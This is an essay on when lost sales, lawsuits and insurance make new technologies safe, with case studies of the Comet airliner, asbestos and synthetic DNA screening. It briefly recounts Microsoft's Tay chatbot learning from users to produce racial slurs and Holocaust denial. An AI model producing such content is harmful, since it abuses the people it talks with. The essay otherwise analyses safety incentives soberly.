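# The limits of market feedback as a safeguard for synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI

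## How buyers, courts and insurers make products safer

Market feedback is the pressure towards safety that lost sales, lawsuits, insurance prices and a bad reputation put on a company whose products do harm. It is a large part of why toasters rarely electrocute anyone and why people board aircraft without much thought. Governments add licences, inspections and bans, but they can regulate many products lightly because the manufacturers already have strong reasons to be careful. Those reasons are weak or missing for some technologies, so society has to work out, for any new and dangerous technology, when it can leave safety to the market and when somebody else has to provide it.

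In *Which Future?*, the text of a talk at the Astera Institute, Michael Nielsen (2026) uses "market-supplied safety" to mean safety techniques that companies have a short- to medium-term interest in developing. One of his examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay quickly learned from users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust, which publicly embarrassed Microsoft. Few customers want to pay for a product that insults them, and Nielsen argues that the episode helped push the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour.

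### Four channels

The most direct pressure on companies to make safer products comes from lost sales. When buyers hear or learn from experience that a product is dangerous, they buy from somebody else or insist on a lower price. Revenue falls, and spending on safety looks cheap by comparison. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that buyers can learn about a product's safety before its release or by watching the harm it does afterwards, and that a company that sells unsafe goods also loses reputation. The pressure works best on a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, because a firm that plans to sell once and disappear has much less to lose.

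Companies can also make products safer before anyone gets hurt, because they anticipate the reaction to a dangerous one. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives food and toys as examples where this makes even the first version on sale usually safe. He adds that regulators often helped.

Lawsuits can hold a company accountable even when its customers do not know enough to stop buying from it. If a court finds that a product caused an injury and that the manufacturer is legally responsible, the manufacturer must compensate the victim, and that prospect gives it a reason to take care beforehand. People who never bought the product can also sue, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. But the victim must know what caused the injury and prove it, and the defendant must have enough money to pay. Under many legal rules, the victim must also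 show that the company was careless.

Insurance turns a rare and possibly ruinous loss into a yearly premium. An insurer that covers a manufacturer against claims sets the premium by estimating how likely those claims are and how large they might be. It can also inspect the factory, demand changes or refuse cover. If the manufacturer makes the product safer, and the insurer can tell, the premium falls, which gives the manufacturer a financial reason to reduce the risk before an accident happens. But the insurer needs some record of past losses to calculate the premium, and enough money to pay claims. Askell and colleagues point out that harm from an AI system might be too large for either the company or its insurer to cover.

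Finally, when one company's product fails, its competitors change their own designs to avoid a similar accident. This requires somebody to find out why the product failed and make the cause public, which the company responsible may be reluctant to do.

### The Comet

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) calls the cycle from harm to safer products the "safety loop". He argues that the loop is strong and fast when a risk falls immediately and obviously on the consumer. His main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner.

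The Comet entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta exactly a year later, and all 43 people on board died. Another broke up near the island of Elba on 10 January 1954, with 35 deaths, and a third near Naples on 8 April 1954, with 21. (Nielsen puts all three crashes in the Comet's first year of service. The dates show that they came later, though within a year of one another.)

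Nielsen first wrote that cracks spread from the corners of the Comet's square windows, and that the crashes stopped after the industry switched to rounded ones. On 16 March 2026 he added a correction to his essay, after a reader, Soren Bjornstad, told him that the square windows were not the problem and that the story came from a misreading of the accident report. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954* explains that the Elba aircraft first gave way at one of two roof openings for the aerials of a navigation system, which had opaque fibreglass panels instead of glass, and not at a passenger window.

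The windows can't be cleared altogether. In the official test after the crashes, another Comet's cabin failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes later experiments on a Comet fuselage that mainly studied such cracks. The FAA's account still blames "squarish" windows, a label it also applies to the roof openings. The myth is the narrower claim that the passengers' square windows brought the aircraft down. The official inquiry blamed the Elba crash on metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, whose skin stretched slightly and relaxed on every flight until it cracked. The inquiry could not give a definite answer for the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), although the same explanation fitted. The official cause of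 the Calcutta crash remains the storm.

According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), De Havilland knew it was going beyond everyone's experience and tested accordingly. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure and believed, as outside experts did, that a cabin which survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, with Comets already flying, the company pressurised the same test section thousands more times. The skin failed after about 18,000 cycles, which seemed an ample margin over the planned life of 10,000 flights.

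The test itself produced the margin because, according to the FAA, the early overpressure had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The cabins that carried passengers had never had this treatment. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900.

Market incentives make a company look for faults, but they do not guarantee that it will find them. De Havilland had strong commercial reasons to build a safe aircraft and spent more on safety than the law required. The aircraft was still unsafe, because neither the company nor anyone else yet understood how pressurised cabins age. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a company with inaccurate information about its own product will invest too little in safety.

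### Who fixed the aeroplane

Customers were only partly responsible for what followed. The first buyers were the Minister of Supply and the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), not members of the public. They contracted for Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew, so they could not have chosen the aircraft for its safety record.

After the Elba crash the Comets stopped flying, and de Havilland modified everything it could imagine as the cause, which did not include fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954 and passengers came back. Sixteen days later the Naples aircraft broke up. De Havilland must have been under about as much commercial pressure in those weeks as a company can face, and it responded energetically, but nobody knew what to fix.

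The state found the cause of the crash. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater television cameras and had recovered 70 per cent of the wreck by the end of August 1954. At Farnborough the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, built a water tank around a whole Comet that BOAC had given up for testing. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how the engineers pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of high flight while jacks flexed the wings, reproducing the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded when it failed. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real. The investigators then knew which part of the Elba wreck to look for, and they found the cracked roof section within hours of starting a new search.

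Regulators also helped. The British authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness after Naples, so passengers did not have to judge for themselves whether it was safe to fly again. In July 1956 a revised rule required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland had been misled by using the same cabin for both.

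The market punished de Havilland and gave its competitors an opening. Four years passed before a redesigned Comet carried paying passengers again, and Nielsen notes that sales never recovered. The FAA explains that Boeing and others designed their jets to be "fail-safe", with spare structure to carry the load if one part cracked, whereas de Havilland had assigned each critical part a safe lifespan and relied on replacing it in time. It is harder to say whether Boeing chose this approach because of the Comet, but every manufacturer could read the court's report, and the FAA says the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised fuselages fatigue. If the findings had stayed in de Havilland's files, the fourth channel would have carried very little.

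The role of courts and insurers is less clear. The inquiry found that nobody had been negligent, so a lawsuit that depended on proving carelessness would have been hard to win. The rules of the Air Registration Board, which wrote Britain's technical requirements for aircraft, gave insurers, airlines and manufacturers four representatives each among its eighteen members. Two thirds of the board therefore came from businesses that stood to lose money in a crash, which makes it hard to separate regulation from market feedback.

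Flying has since become very safe. Nielsen estimates that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fifty-fold over the last fifty years, and he counts even Boeing's losses over its 737 MAX as a sign that the feedback loop still works. Airlines, manufacturers, investigators and regulators all contributed to the fall in deaths, and it is hard to divide the credit among them. Nielsen also recalls asking the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he had a free hand. The answer was rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer but which airlines will not install because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as evidence of how little is left to fix. That seems right, but it also shows customers blocking a safety measure. Buyers reward safety when they care about it and can see it, but they sometimes prefer a slightly less safe product.

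### The conditions behind the success

Aviation suits market feedback unusually well because the people who buy tickets are the ones who would die in a crash. Crashes are also sudden and widely reported, and the aircraft's manufacturer is easy to identify. The standard economic case for leaving safety to the market rests on more general versions of these conditions. As Askell and colleagues describe it, unsafe products sell badly if companies and buyers both know how dangerous the products are, and if buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference. Buyers must therefore bear the harm, see it soon and be able to trace it to the product.

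Market feedback fails for cigarettes and asbestos because the harm is delayed. Users bear much of it, but it appears decades after the purchase, when the link to any one product is hard to prove. Feedback also fails when a product harms people who neither made nor bought it, which economists call a negative externality. For example, a factory's customers can be satisfied with its products even though it pollutes a river.

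Many products harm buyers and third parties at once. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both the driver and pedestrians, so a driver who insists on good brakes for his own sake also protects pedestrians. Third parties are at much greater risk when the feature that threatens them does the buyer no harm, or is what the buyer wants.

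Safety can also be a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so private buyers pay for too little of it. Fire protection is partly a public good, since a fireproof wall also protects the house next door. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, partly because of a fire code that many people dislike and few would follow in full if they could choose. Nielsen thinks the public-good model fits collective safety only imperfectly, but it correctly predicts that the market tends to supply less safety than people need.

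He also warns against calling every failure an "externality". Car companies long opposed seatbelt laws, though most of the people seatbelts save are the companies' own customers. Sometimes the market removes one danger and adds another, as when refrigerator makers replaced poisonous ammonia with gases that turned out to damage the ozone layer.

Some economists doubt that government must step in whenever a condition for market feedback fails. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that competition can produce safety as a by-product. Companies competing to sell the best coding assistant may develop AI that people can control more precisely, even if none of them set out to make AI safe. Regulators also often know less than the companies do. The European Union's first draft of its AI law, from 2021, was more than a hundred pages long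 and never mentioned large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Given this uncertainty, Bryan and Teodoridis lean towards making companies pay for harm afterwards, and would restrict a technology in advance only where the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

The Comet partly supports their view. The rules lagged behind the manufacturer, and a regulator in 1950 could not have demanded a test that nobody knew was necessary. But paying for harm afterwards makes sense only if society can recover from the first accident. The Comet crashes killed 99 people, but the rest of the world survived and could learn from them. Askell and colleagues worry that waiting to see what goes wrong leaves people exposed when the failure might be catastrophic or impossible to reverse.

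### Three technologies

Synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI make these conditions harder to meet, partly because all three are dual use, meaning that people can use them to help or to harm. Nielsen thinks this is unavoidable in any technology based on a deep enough understanding of nature, because someone who learns to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make things worse.

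Synthetic biology means designing and building biological parts and organisms, often with DNA that specialist companies make to order. Patients already benefit from products such as Zolgensma, which treats the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy by using a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells. The knowledge that helps researchers design a better delivery virus could also help someone design a more dangerous one, and most victims of an epidemic would not be customers of the DNA companies. One safeguard is DNA synthesis screening, in which a company checks its orders, and the customers who place them, for dangerous sequences and uses.

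Nanotechnology can mean either engineered nanomaterials or molecular manufacturing. Engineered nanomaterials, which companies already sell, have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) that give them new properties. Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build objects molecule by molecule with programmable machines that might be able to copy themselves. Nobody has built such a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Nielsen quotes, warned in 2002 that if destructive machines could replicate in the natural environment, a single breach of a ban might be terminal. Nanomaterials raise fairly ordinary questions about products and their users, but a self-copying machine might do its damage before any customer could complain.

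Individuals, companies and public bodies all use AI, and they punish some faults quickly, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay. Nielsen believes that nearly all the work leading AI companies do to make their models behave as intended also serves their business goals. Askell and colleagues are less sure that buyers can judge the result, because even the people who build a neural network, the kind of program behind these models, struggle to explain its decisions. They also expect much of the harm to reach people who are not customers. For example, if a court buys biased software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer.

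## How to judge whether the cost of harm reaches the company that causes it

A company will usually pay for a safeguard if the harm that it prevents would have cost the company more. To predict whether market feedback will make a new technology safe, one therefore has to follow the cost of an accident from the victims back to the company, and see how much of it goes missing on the way. Five questions, asked in order, cover most of the places where it can go missing:

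1. Who suffers the harm?
2. How soon does the harm show?
3. Can anyone trace it to one company?
4. Could that company pay?
5. Would anyone be left to learn from the first disaster?

It makes sense to start with who the victims are, because customers can punish a company by buying something else, whereas strangers depend on lawsuits or the government. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, divides accidents the same way. He concludes from a review of economic models that legal liability matters less when the victims are customers, because the market already pushes the company to take care. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in finding uses for insurance, but here he argues that insurers have little to add. He also finds that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the less care companies tend to take. So a danger that customers can't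 see may be controlled little better than a danger to strangers.

Delay weakens the pressure on a company even when the victims are its customers, as with cigarettes. It also makes the later questions harder to answer, because after thirty years the records may be lost and the company may have closed.

Harm is hardest to trace when many sources each contribute a little to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls. A family would find it very hard to prove which power station caused a relative's death, but the controls don't require such proof.

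It is easy to confuse whether a company can be caught with whether it can pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that legal scholars have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose to keep them separate. If companies escape half the time, a court could in principle make up for it by doubling the damages whenever it catches one, but doubling the damages has no effect on a company that has already run out of money.

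The answer to the last question can override all the others. Investigators and competitors could learn from the Comet crashes, but a disaster that destroyed a society's institutions, or killed everyone, would leave nobody able to learn from it.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company

Most of this fits into one formula:

V = (p₀ − p₁) × min(L, A) × q ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

V is what the safeguard is worth to the company each year. The yearly chance of disaster is p₀ without the safeguard and p₁ with it. L is the total loss from the disaster, A is the company's assets, and min(L, A) is the smaller of the two, because a company can't lose more than it has. The chance that victims can trace the disaster to the company is q. The company pays after t years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future payments. If V is more than the safeguard costs per year, the company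 has a financial reason to buy it.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100bn disaster from 1% to 0.1%. On average it prevents $900m of harm a year, eighteen times its cost, so society would benefit from it. The company's financial incentive to adopt it depends on how much of that $900m the company itself would otherwise lose.

| Who is deciding, and what they would have to pay | Yearly value of the safeguard | Worth $50m a year? |
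|---|---|---|
| Society, which bears the whole loss | $900m | Yes |
| Company with $5bn, always traced, pays at once | $45m | No |
| The same company, traced half the time | $22.5m | No |
| The same company, traced half the time, pays ten years later (discount rate 10%) | about $8.7m | No |
| Company with $500bn, traced half the time, pays ten years later | about $173m | Yes |

The company's limited assets weaken its incentive the most. They cut the safeguard's value to the company to a twentieth, even before tracing and delay are taken into account. If victims could always trace the disaster and collect at once, the safeguard would still cost the smaller company $5m a year more than it was worth to it. With half of disasters traced and a ten-year delay, a company needs about $28.8bn in assets before the safeguard pays for itself.

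It is right to discount the company's bill but not society's loss if only the lawsuit is slow, because the victims suffer immediately. If the harm itself takes ten years to appear, society should discount its loss too. At the same rate, the safeguard is then worth $347m a year, which is still about seven times what it costs.

The formula leaves out some things that can matter a lot. It counts only what victims recover through the courts, so lost sales have to be added when customers know they are in danger. It assumes strict liability, under which the company must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. It also treats the chances of disaster as known, although they may be little better than guesses for a technology with no record of accidents. And if a disaster would leave no working courts, q is zero and the company saves nothing in damages by preventing it, however rich it is.

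### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. This leaves victims without full compensation, and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that it also changes how people behave before any accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat a potential liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he would lose everything in both cases.

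In Shavell's model, people choose how much care to take by weighing its cost against the damages they expect to pay. Under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level, people with more assets take more care. Businesses can have this problem too. Shavell mentions hotel fires, oil spills and drugs with bad side effects as accidents that could cost more than the responsible business is worth.

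Judgment-proof companies also do things that they shouldn't do at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because others would bear most of those losses. The $5bn company in the example above is in the same position. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay damages of at most $50m a year (1% of $5bn), so a product that earns $60m a year looks worth selling, although the disasters it risks cost society $1bn a year on average. The company also gains nothing by making a disaster smaller unless it can bring the damage below $5bn, so it has no financial reason to adopt a measure that would cut the loss from $100bn to $20bn.

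Shavell shows that people with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer has more money to pay for harm and can demand precautions. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that he would never have had to bear. For the $5bn company facing the $100bn disaster, the proportion is 95%. Full cover would cost the company at least $1bn a year and remove an expected bill of $50m a year. The company would rather stay uninsured, which is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

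The legal rule makes some difference. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking care removes its liability instead of just making a payout less likely. Shavell finds that this gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care. In the example, if a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it saves the $5bn company $50m a year instead of $45m, just enough to cover the safeguard's cost. If half of disasters go untraced, the saving no longer covers that cost. The incentive also depends on the court knowing what the company should have done, which nobody knew before the Comet crashed.

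Economists have since found reasons to think the problem is sometimes milder than this. One is that a company facing ruin may as well spend its money on precautions, because it would lose that money anyway if the disaster happened. In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2006), Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest argue that this can lead to too much care when the precaution makes an accident less likely, but not when it only makes the accident smaller. Trout adds that the effect matters less when accidents are rarer. In the example, it takes about $50,000 off the $50m price of the safeguard, so it can be ignored for rare catastrophes.

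Future profits are more important, because when a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose what it would have earned as well as what it already has. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears ruin by lawsuits may even take more care than it should. If the $5bn company also expects future profits worth $30bn, it has $35bn at stake and would buy the safeguard after all. A company's stock market value includes the profits investors expect, so it is a better guide to the company's incentives than the assets in its accounts.

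But the same model predicts that a company struggling to stay profitable will take even less care than its small assets suggest, because safety spending brings bankruptcy closer. Trout cites studies which found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though he notes that a shortage of money could also explain this. Companies that are important enough may also expect the government to rescue them, as it rescued banks in the 2008 financial crisis. They would then have less to fear from a disaster than a company that would be left to go bankrupt.

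I expect the basic effect to survive these complications, and the evidence Trout reviews supports it. He reports that studies of environmental damage found strong signs that companies unable to pay for harm took less care to avoid it.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a good case for testing these questions because enough time has passed to see how it turned out. It is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and in the twentieth century American companies put it in insulation, roofing, floor tiles and car brakes. People who inhale the fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years of diagnosis.

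Many of the victims of asbestos were workers, who breathed in a material that an employer or builder had often chosen. The buyer got cheap and effective fireproofing, while the damage to other people's lungs stayed invisible for decades. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives estimates of between 27 million and 100 million Americans exposed.

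The dangers of asbestos went unseen even though the scientific evidence existed. According to GAO, the link with asbestosis was known by 1900 and the link with mesothelioma by 1960, yet American consumption kept growing until 1973. In the early lawsuits that succeeded, the victims' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had either known of the dangers and hidden them or could reasonably have foreseen them. The Comet's manufacturer, by contrast, looked hard for faults and missed one. Silence was profitable for the asbestos companies because any damages would come due much later. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of damages due in thirty years costs a company less than six cents today.

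Asbestos disease could be traced only in part. Mesothelioma is strong evidence that someone was exposed to asbestos, but it doesn't show which company's asbestos was responsible. Lung cancer doesn't show even that asbestos was the cause, since death records don't distinguish the cases it caused. GAO describes a typical claimant as a man over 60 who worked at numerous building sites and shipyards, and whose employers may no longer have accurate records. Claimants responded by suing as many companies as they could. EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion* reports that a typical claimant was naming 60 to 70 defendants, up from about 20 two decades earlier.

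A federal appeals court first upheld a judgment against asbestos manufacturers in 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. The claims that followed were far more than many companies could pay. Manville, once the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 (Los Angeles Times, 1994), and GAO counted about 100 companies that had gone bankrupt by 2011 at least partly because of asbestos. Bankrupt companies could transfer their asbestos debts, along with some of their assets, to trusts that pay victims.

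These trusts' payouts show roughly how far the harm exceeded what the companies had left. The median trust paid 25% of the agreed value of a claim, according to a study that GAO cites. Lederer (2005) told the US Senate that Manville's trust had received about $2.2bn in 1988 and more than 690,000 claims since, or roughly $3,200 a claim before any investment returns. The trust paid only 10% of each claim until 2000 and then cut the share to 5%. The Celotex Asbestos Trust, which pays claims against another bankrupt manufacturer, has paid 7% since June 2023.

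Companies can face very large liability costs that still come too late to prevent the harm, as happened with asbestos. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that businesses and insurers had spent more than $70bn by the end of 2002, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2002) cited forecasts of an eventual total of $200bn to $275bn. Most of these costs arrived after the asbestos was in buildings and the fibres were in people's lungs, when they could no longer change the decisions that had put them there.

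The cost also fell on the wrong companies. By 2002, at least 8,400 companies and other bodies had been sued. Carroll and colleagues found defendants in 75 of the 83 industries in the official classification, including textile and food companies whose workers never routinely handled asbestos. They point out that if business leaders think lawsuits have little to do with their own behaviour, those leaders have no reason to improve it. Tracing harm badly therefore weakens the incentive to be careful, because careless companies may escape paying and careful ones may pay anyway.

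Society survived the harm from asbestos and learned from it, though far too late for many people. Consumption fell for three decades after 1973, but it is hard to say how much the courts contributed, because a 1970 federal law had also introduced limits on workplace exposure.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawsuits come late, but it is also hard for the government to step in early. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people don't know enough about its harms to control it well. By the time they do, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist control.

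Early in a technology's development, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of disaster or the size of the loss, so neither the company nor a regulator can tell which safeguards are worth buying. Later the estimates improve, but safeguards become more expensive, because they now require replacing equipment already in use and changing established habits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which Americans were driving by the million before anyone began to clean up their exhaust.

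The article also argues that the dilemma is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new kind of factory, for example, may release a pollutant whose spread and health effects regulators already understand. Rich countries have had most of their successes in environmental and safety regulation with risks of this kind. They have also done well with some complicated systems, such as nuclear power and aviation, where a fairly small number of competent organisations run the dangerous equipment and can build in several layers of protection. They have found it easier to control risks from scientific research than risks from products already in wide use.

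Risks have been harder to control when the harm works in a new way, when it depends on how people react to the technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability with many uses. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes a political bias that makes ignorance more dangerous. When nobody is sure how many fish can be caught without depleting a fishery, for example, the people who profit from fishing push for an optimistic estimate and tend to get it. The same bias is likely in other industries, because the benefits of a new technology are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everybody.

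Asbestos only partly fits the dilemma. The harm to workers' lungs was known long before the industry peaked, so ignorance can't explain most of the delay. Knowing about a danger early helps only if someone with the power to act also has a reason to.

The more serious problem with the worst technologies is that it may be impossible to catch up late. The article acknowledges that letting control lag and then catch up works only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Regulators could clean up car exhaust after the fact because each year's cars did limited harm, but they could not do this after a single disaster that left nothing to regulate.

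### Owners who would die too

All this treats the company as if it cared only about money. But a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the company's owners and managers, and their families. One might think this gives them enough reason to prevent it, even if no court could ever make them pay.

I think this objection is partly right, and a rough calculation shows where it fails. Suppose the disaster in the example would kill everyone on Earth, and each owner would pay $90,000 a year to cut his own yearly chance of death by 0.9 percentage points. A founder who owns a tenth of the company would bear $5m of the safeguard's $50m cost, far more than he would pay for his own safety. A small shareholder whose part of the cost is $500 would gladly pay it. If the company has more than about 560 owners who would each pay $90,000, the safeguard is worth more to them together than it costs.

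So owners who understood the risk might well insist on a cheap safeguard. They would be less likely to accept an expensive one, such as giving up the product altogether. Ten thousand owners would together pay at most $900m a year to save their own lives, and would reject anything that cost more, even though about 800,000 times as many people would die. Each owner bears a tiny share of the total loss but keeps a much larger share of the profits. If a disaster would kill many people but not everyone, most owners could expect to survive, so the objection has little force.

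The calculation also assumes that the owners know the odds. Trout reports wide agreement among behavioural economists that people buy too little insurance against unlikely catastrophes, even when the loss would be their own. An owner who underestimates the yearly risk by a factor of 100 will pay $900 to reduce it instead of $90,000. Founders and investors are also likely to be people who think the company's product is safe, since the most worried would have stayed away. Even an owner who judges the danger correctly may see no point in holding back if a rival would go ahead anyway.

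## Applying the test to synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by post. A researcher sends a company the genetic sequence they want, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. The method is decades old, but the products keep getting longer. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, describes how scientists can now join pieces of synthetic DNA into genes, and even into the complete genomes of bacteria and viruses. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA itself, without sending an order to anyone.

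Nearly all synthetic DNA goes into useful work such as vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial biotechnology. But Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, point out that it could let someone create a pathogen without having a live sample. Governments therefore can no longer rely only on securing the laboratories that keep a dangerous virus, and also have to consider who can order its genes.

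### What a DNA company checks

Screening starts with the sequence. Software compares each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and flags any that match.

The company also checks the customer. When someone opens an account, it can look for their name on official watchlists, confirm that they work for their stated employer, check that their email address belongs to that institution, and ask what the research is for.

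The software can flag legitimate orders, because people who develop vaccines against dangerous viruses need parts of those viruses. An employee looks for publications, patents or other records that would explain the flagged order, and may ask the customer for proof of a research grant or a safety approval. The employee then ships the order, refuses it or asks for more information. This follow-up takes far longer than the computer search and accounts for most of the cost of screening.

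### The five questions

Screening DNA orders mostly protects people other than the customer. An honest customer is in little danger from his own order, so he has no reason to pay extra for screening. He may even prefer to avoid it, since it can delay his experiment and require him to explain confidential research. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that companies that screen risk losing customers who want fast delivery and few questions. A customer who wanted to start an epidemic would have an even stronger reason to avoid screening. Companies can therefore lose sales for being careful, which is the reverse of how market feedback usually works.

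An epidemic would become obvious much sooner than asbestos disease did, but it would be harder to trace to a company. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. Even if they could show that a virus was synthetic, they would have to find out who had made the DNA and for whom, which they could do only if the company had kept good records. A company that doesn't bother to screen may not bother with records either, so the most careless companies might also be the hardest to catch.

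Covid-19 cost the American economy trillions of dollars, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by Franz, Hovde and Weathers for the American think tank AEI. A DNA company that caused a similar pandemic would go bankrupt after paying a tiny fraction of the damage.

The world would probably survive the first such disaster and learn from it, as it survived Covid-19. But tracing a virus to its source doesn't stop it from spreading, whereas grounding the Comet prevented further crashes.

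### What screening costs

Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates for orders longer than 200 letters. Checking the sequence costs about 10p an order, and checking the customer costs about 95p. Customer checks on a flagged order cost £73, so the 95p is an average over many easy orders and a few hard ones. If the other orders needed no customer checks at all, about one order in 77 would be flagged.

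Screening an order costs a little over £1, which is about 1% of the price of a £100 order. That cost doesn't fall when the price of DNA falls. If competition pushed the price of the same order down to £10, screening would take more than 10% of it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes companies facing this problem, with the price of each letter of DNA dropping while the number of orders to check goes up. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* adds that labour costs are rising, which makes screening more expensive because people do most of the follow-up.

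A company that pays for screening receives very little of the benefit. Suppose a company with assets of £200m fills 500,000 orders a year and spends £525,000 screening them. Suppose also that investigators could trace a disaster to the company half the time and make it pay at once. Screening then saves the company money only if it cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by more than about 1 in 190. If the disaster would cost society £1 trillion, screening is worthwhile for society if it cuts that chance by more than about 1 in 1.9 million. Hardly any company will believe that its orders are dangerous enough for screening to meet the first threshold, but few could be sure that it falls short of the second.

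Franz and colleagues cite a British analysis which found that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often people will try to misuse synthetic DNA. Even if the guess is right, almost all of the benefit goes to the public rather than to the company that pays for the screening.

AI may make the checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models the profiles of 41 researchers, each paired with an imaginary order for a sequence that would raise an alarm. The models did the routine part of the follow-up, such as confirming the researcher's employer, searching sanctions lists and finding related publications. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialist databases, was right on 90.2% of the yes-or-no checks, against 89.0% for two human experts. Checking a customer cost $1.18 with Gemini,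 including the time of a person who made the final decision, and $14.04 with the experts.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The two experts helped write the study and were not professional screeners, and one builds screening software for a living. The costs also leave out correspondence with the customer after the first decision. AI can probably still remove much of the clerical expense, but it can't bring back the revenue from orders that a company refuses, or from customers who leave because a rival asks fewer questions.

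### An honour system

On these numbers, one might expect no company to screen unless the law required it. The larger companies did so anyway.

In 2006 the Guardian, a British newspaper, bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists this purchase and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA among the events that exposed the weakness of existing safeguards. Later that year, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended concentrating on the point where customers order DNA and companies supply it.

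Companies began screening orders in the late 2000s. In 2009 some leading ones formed a trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), and agreed on a common protocol, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a supplier that didn't screen. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) that November and the final version in October 2010. Companies were free to ignore the guidance, and the department did not revise it until the 2020s. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that the current version also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesis machines identify dangerous sequences before a machine builds them.

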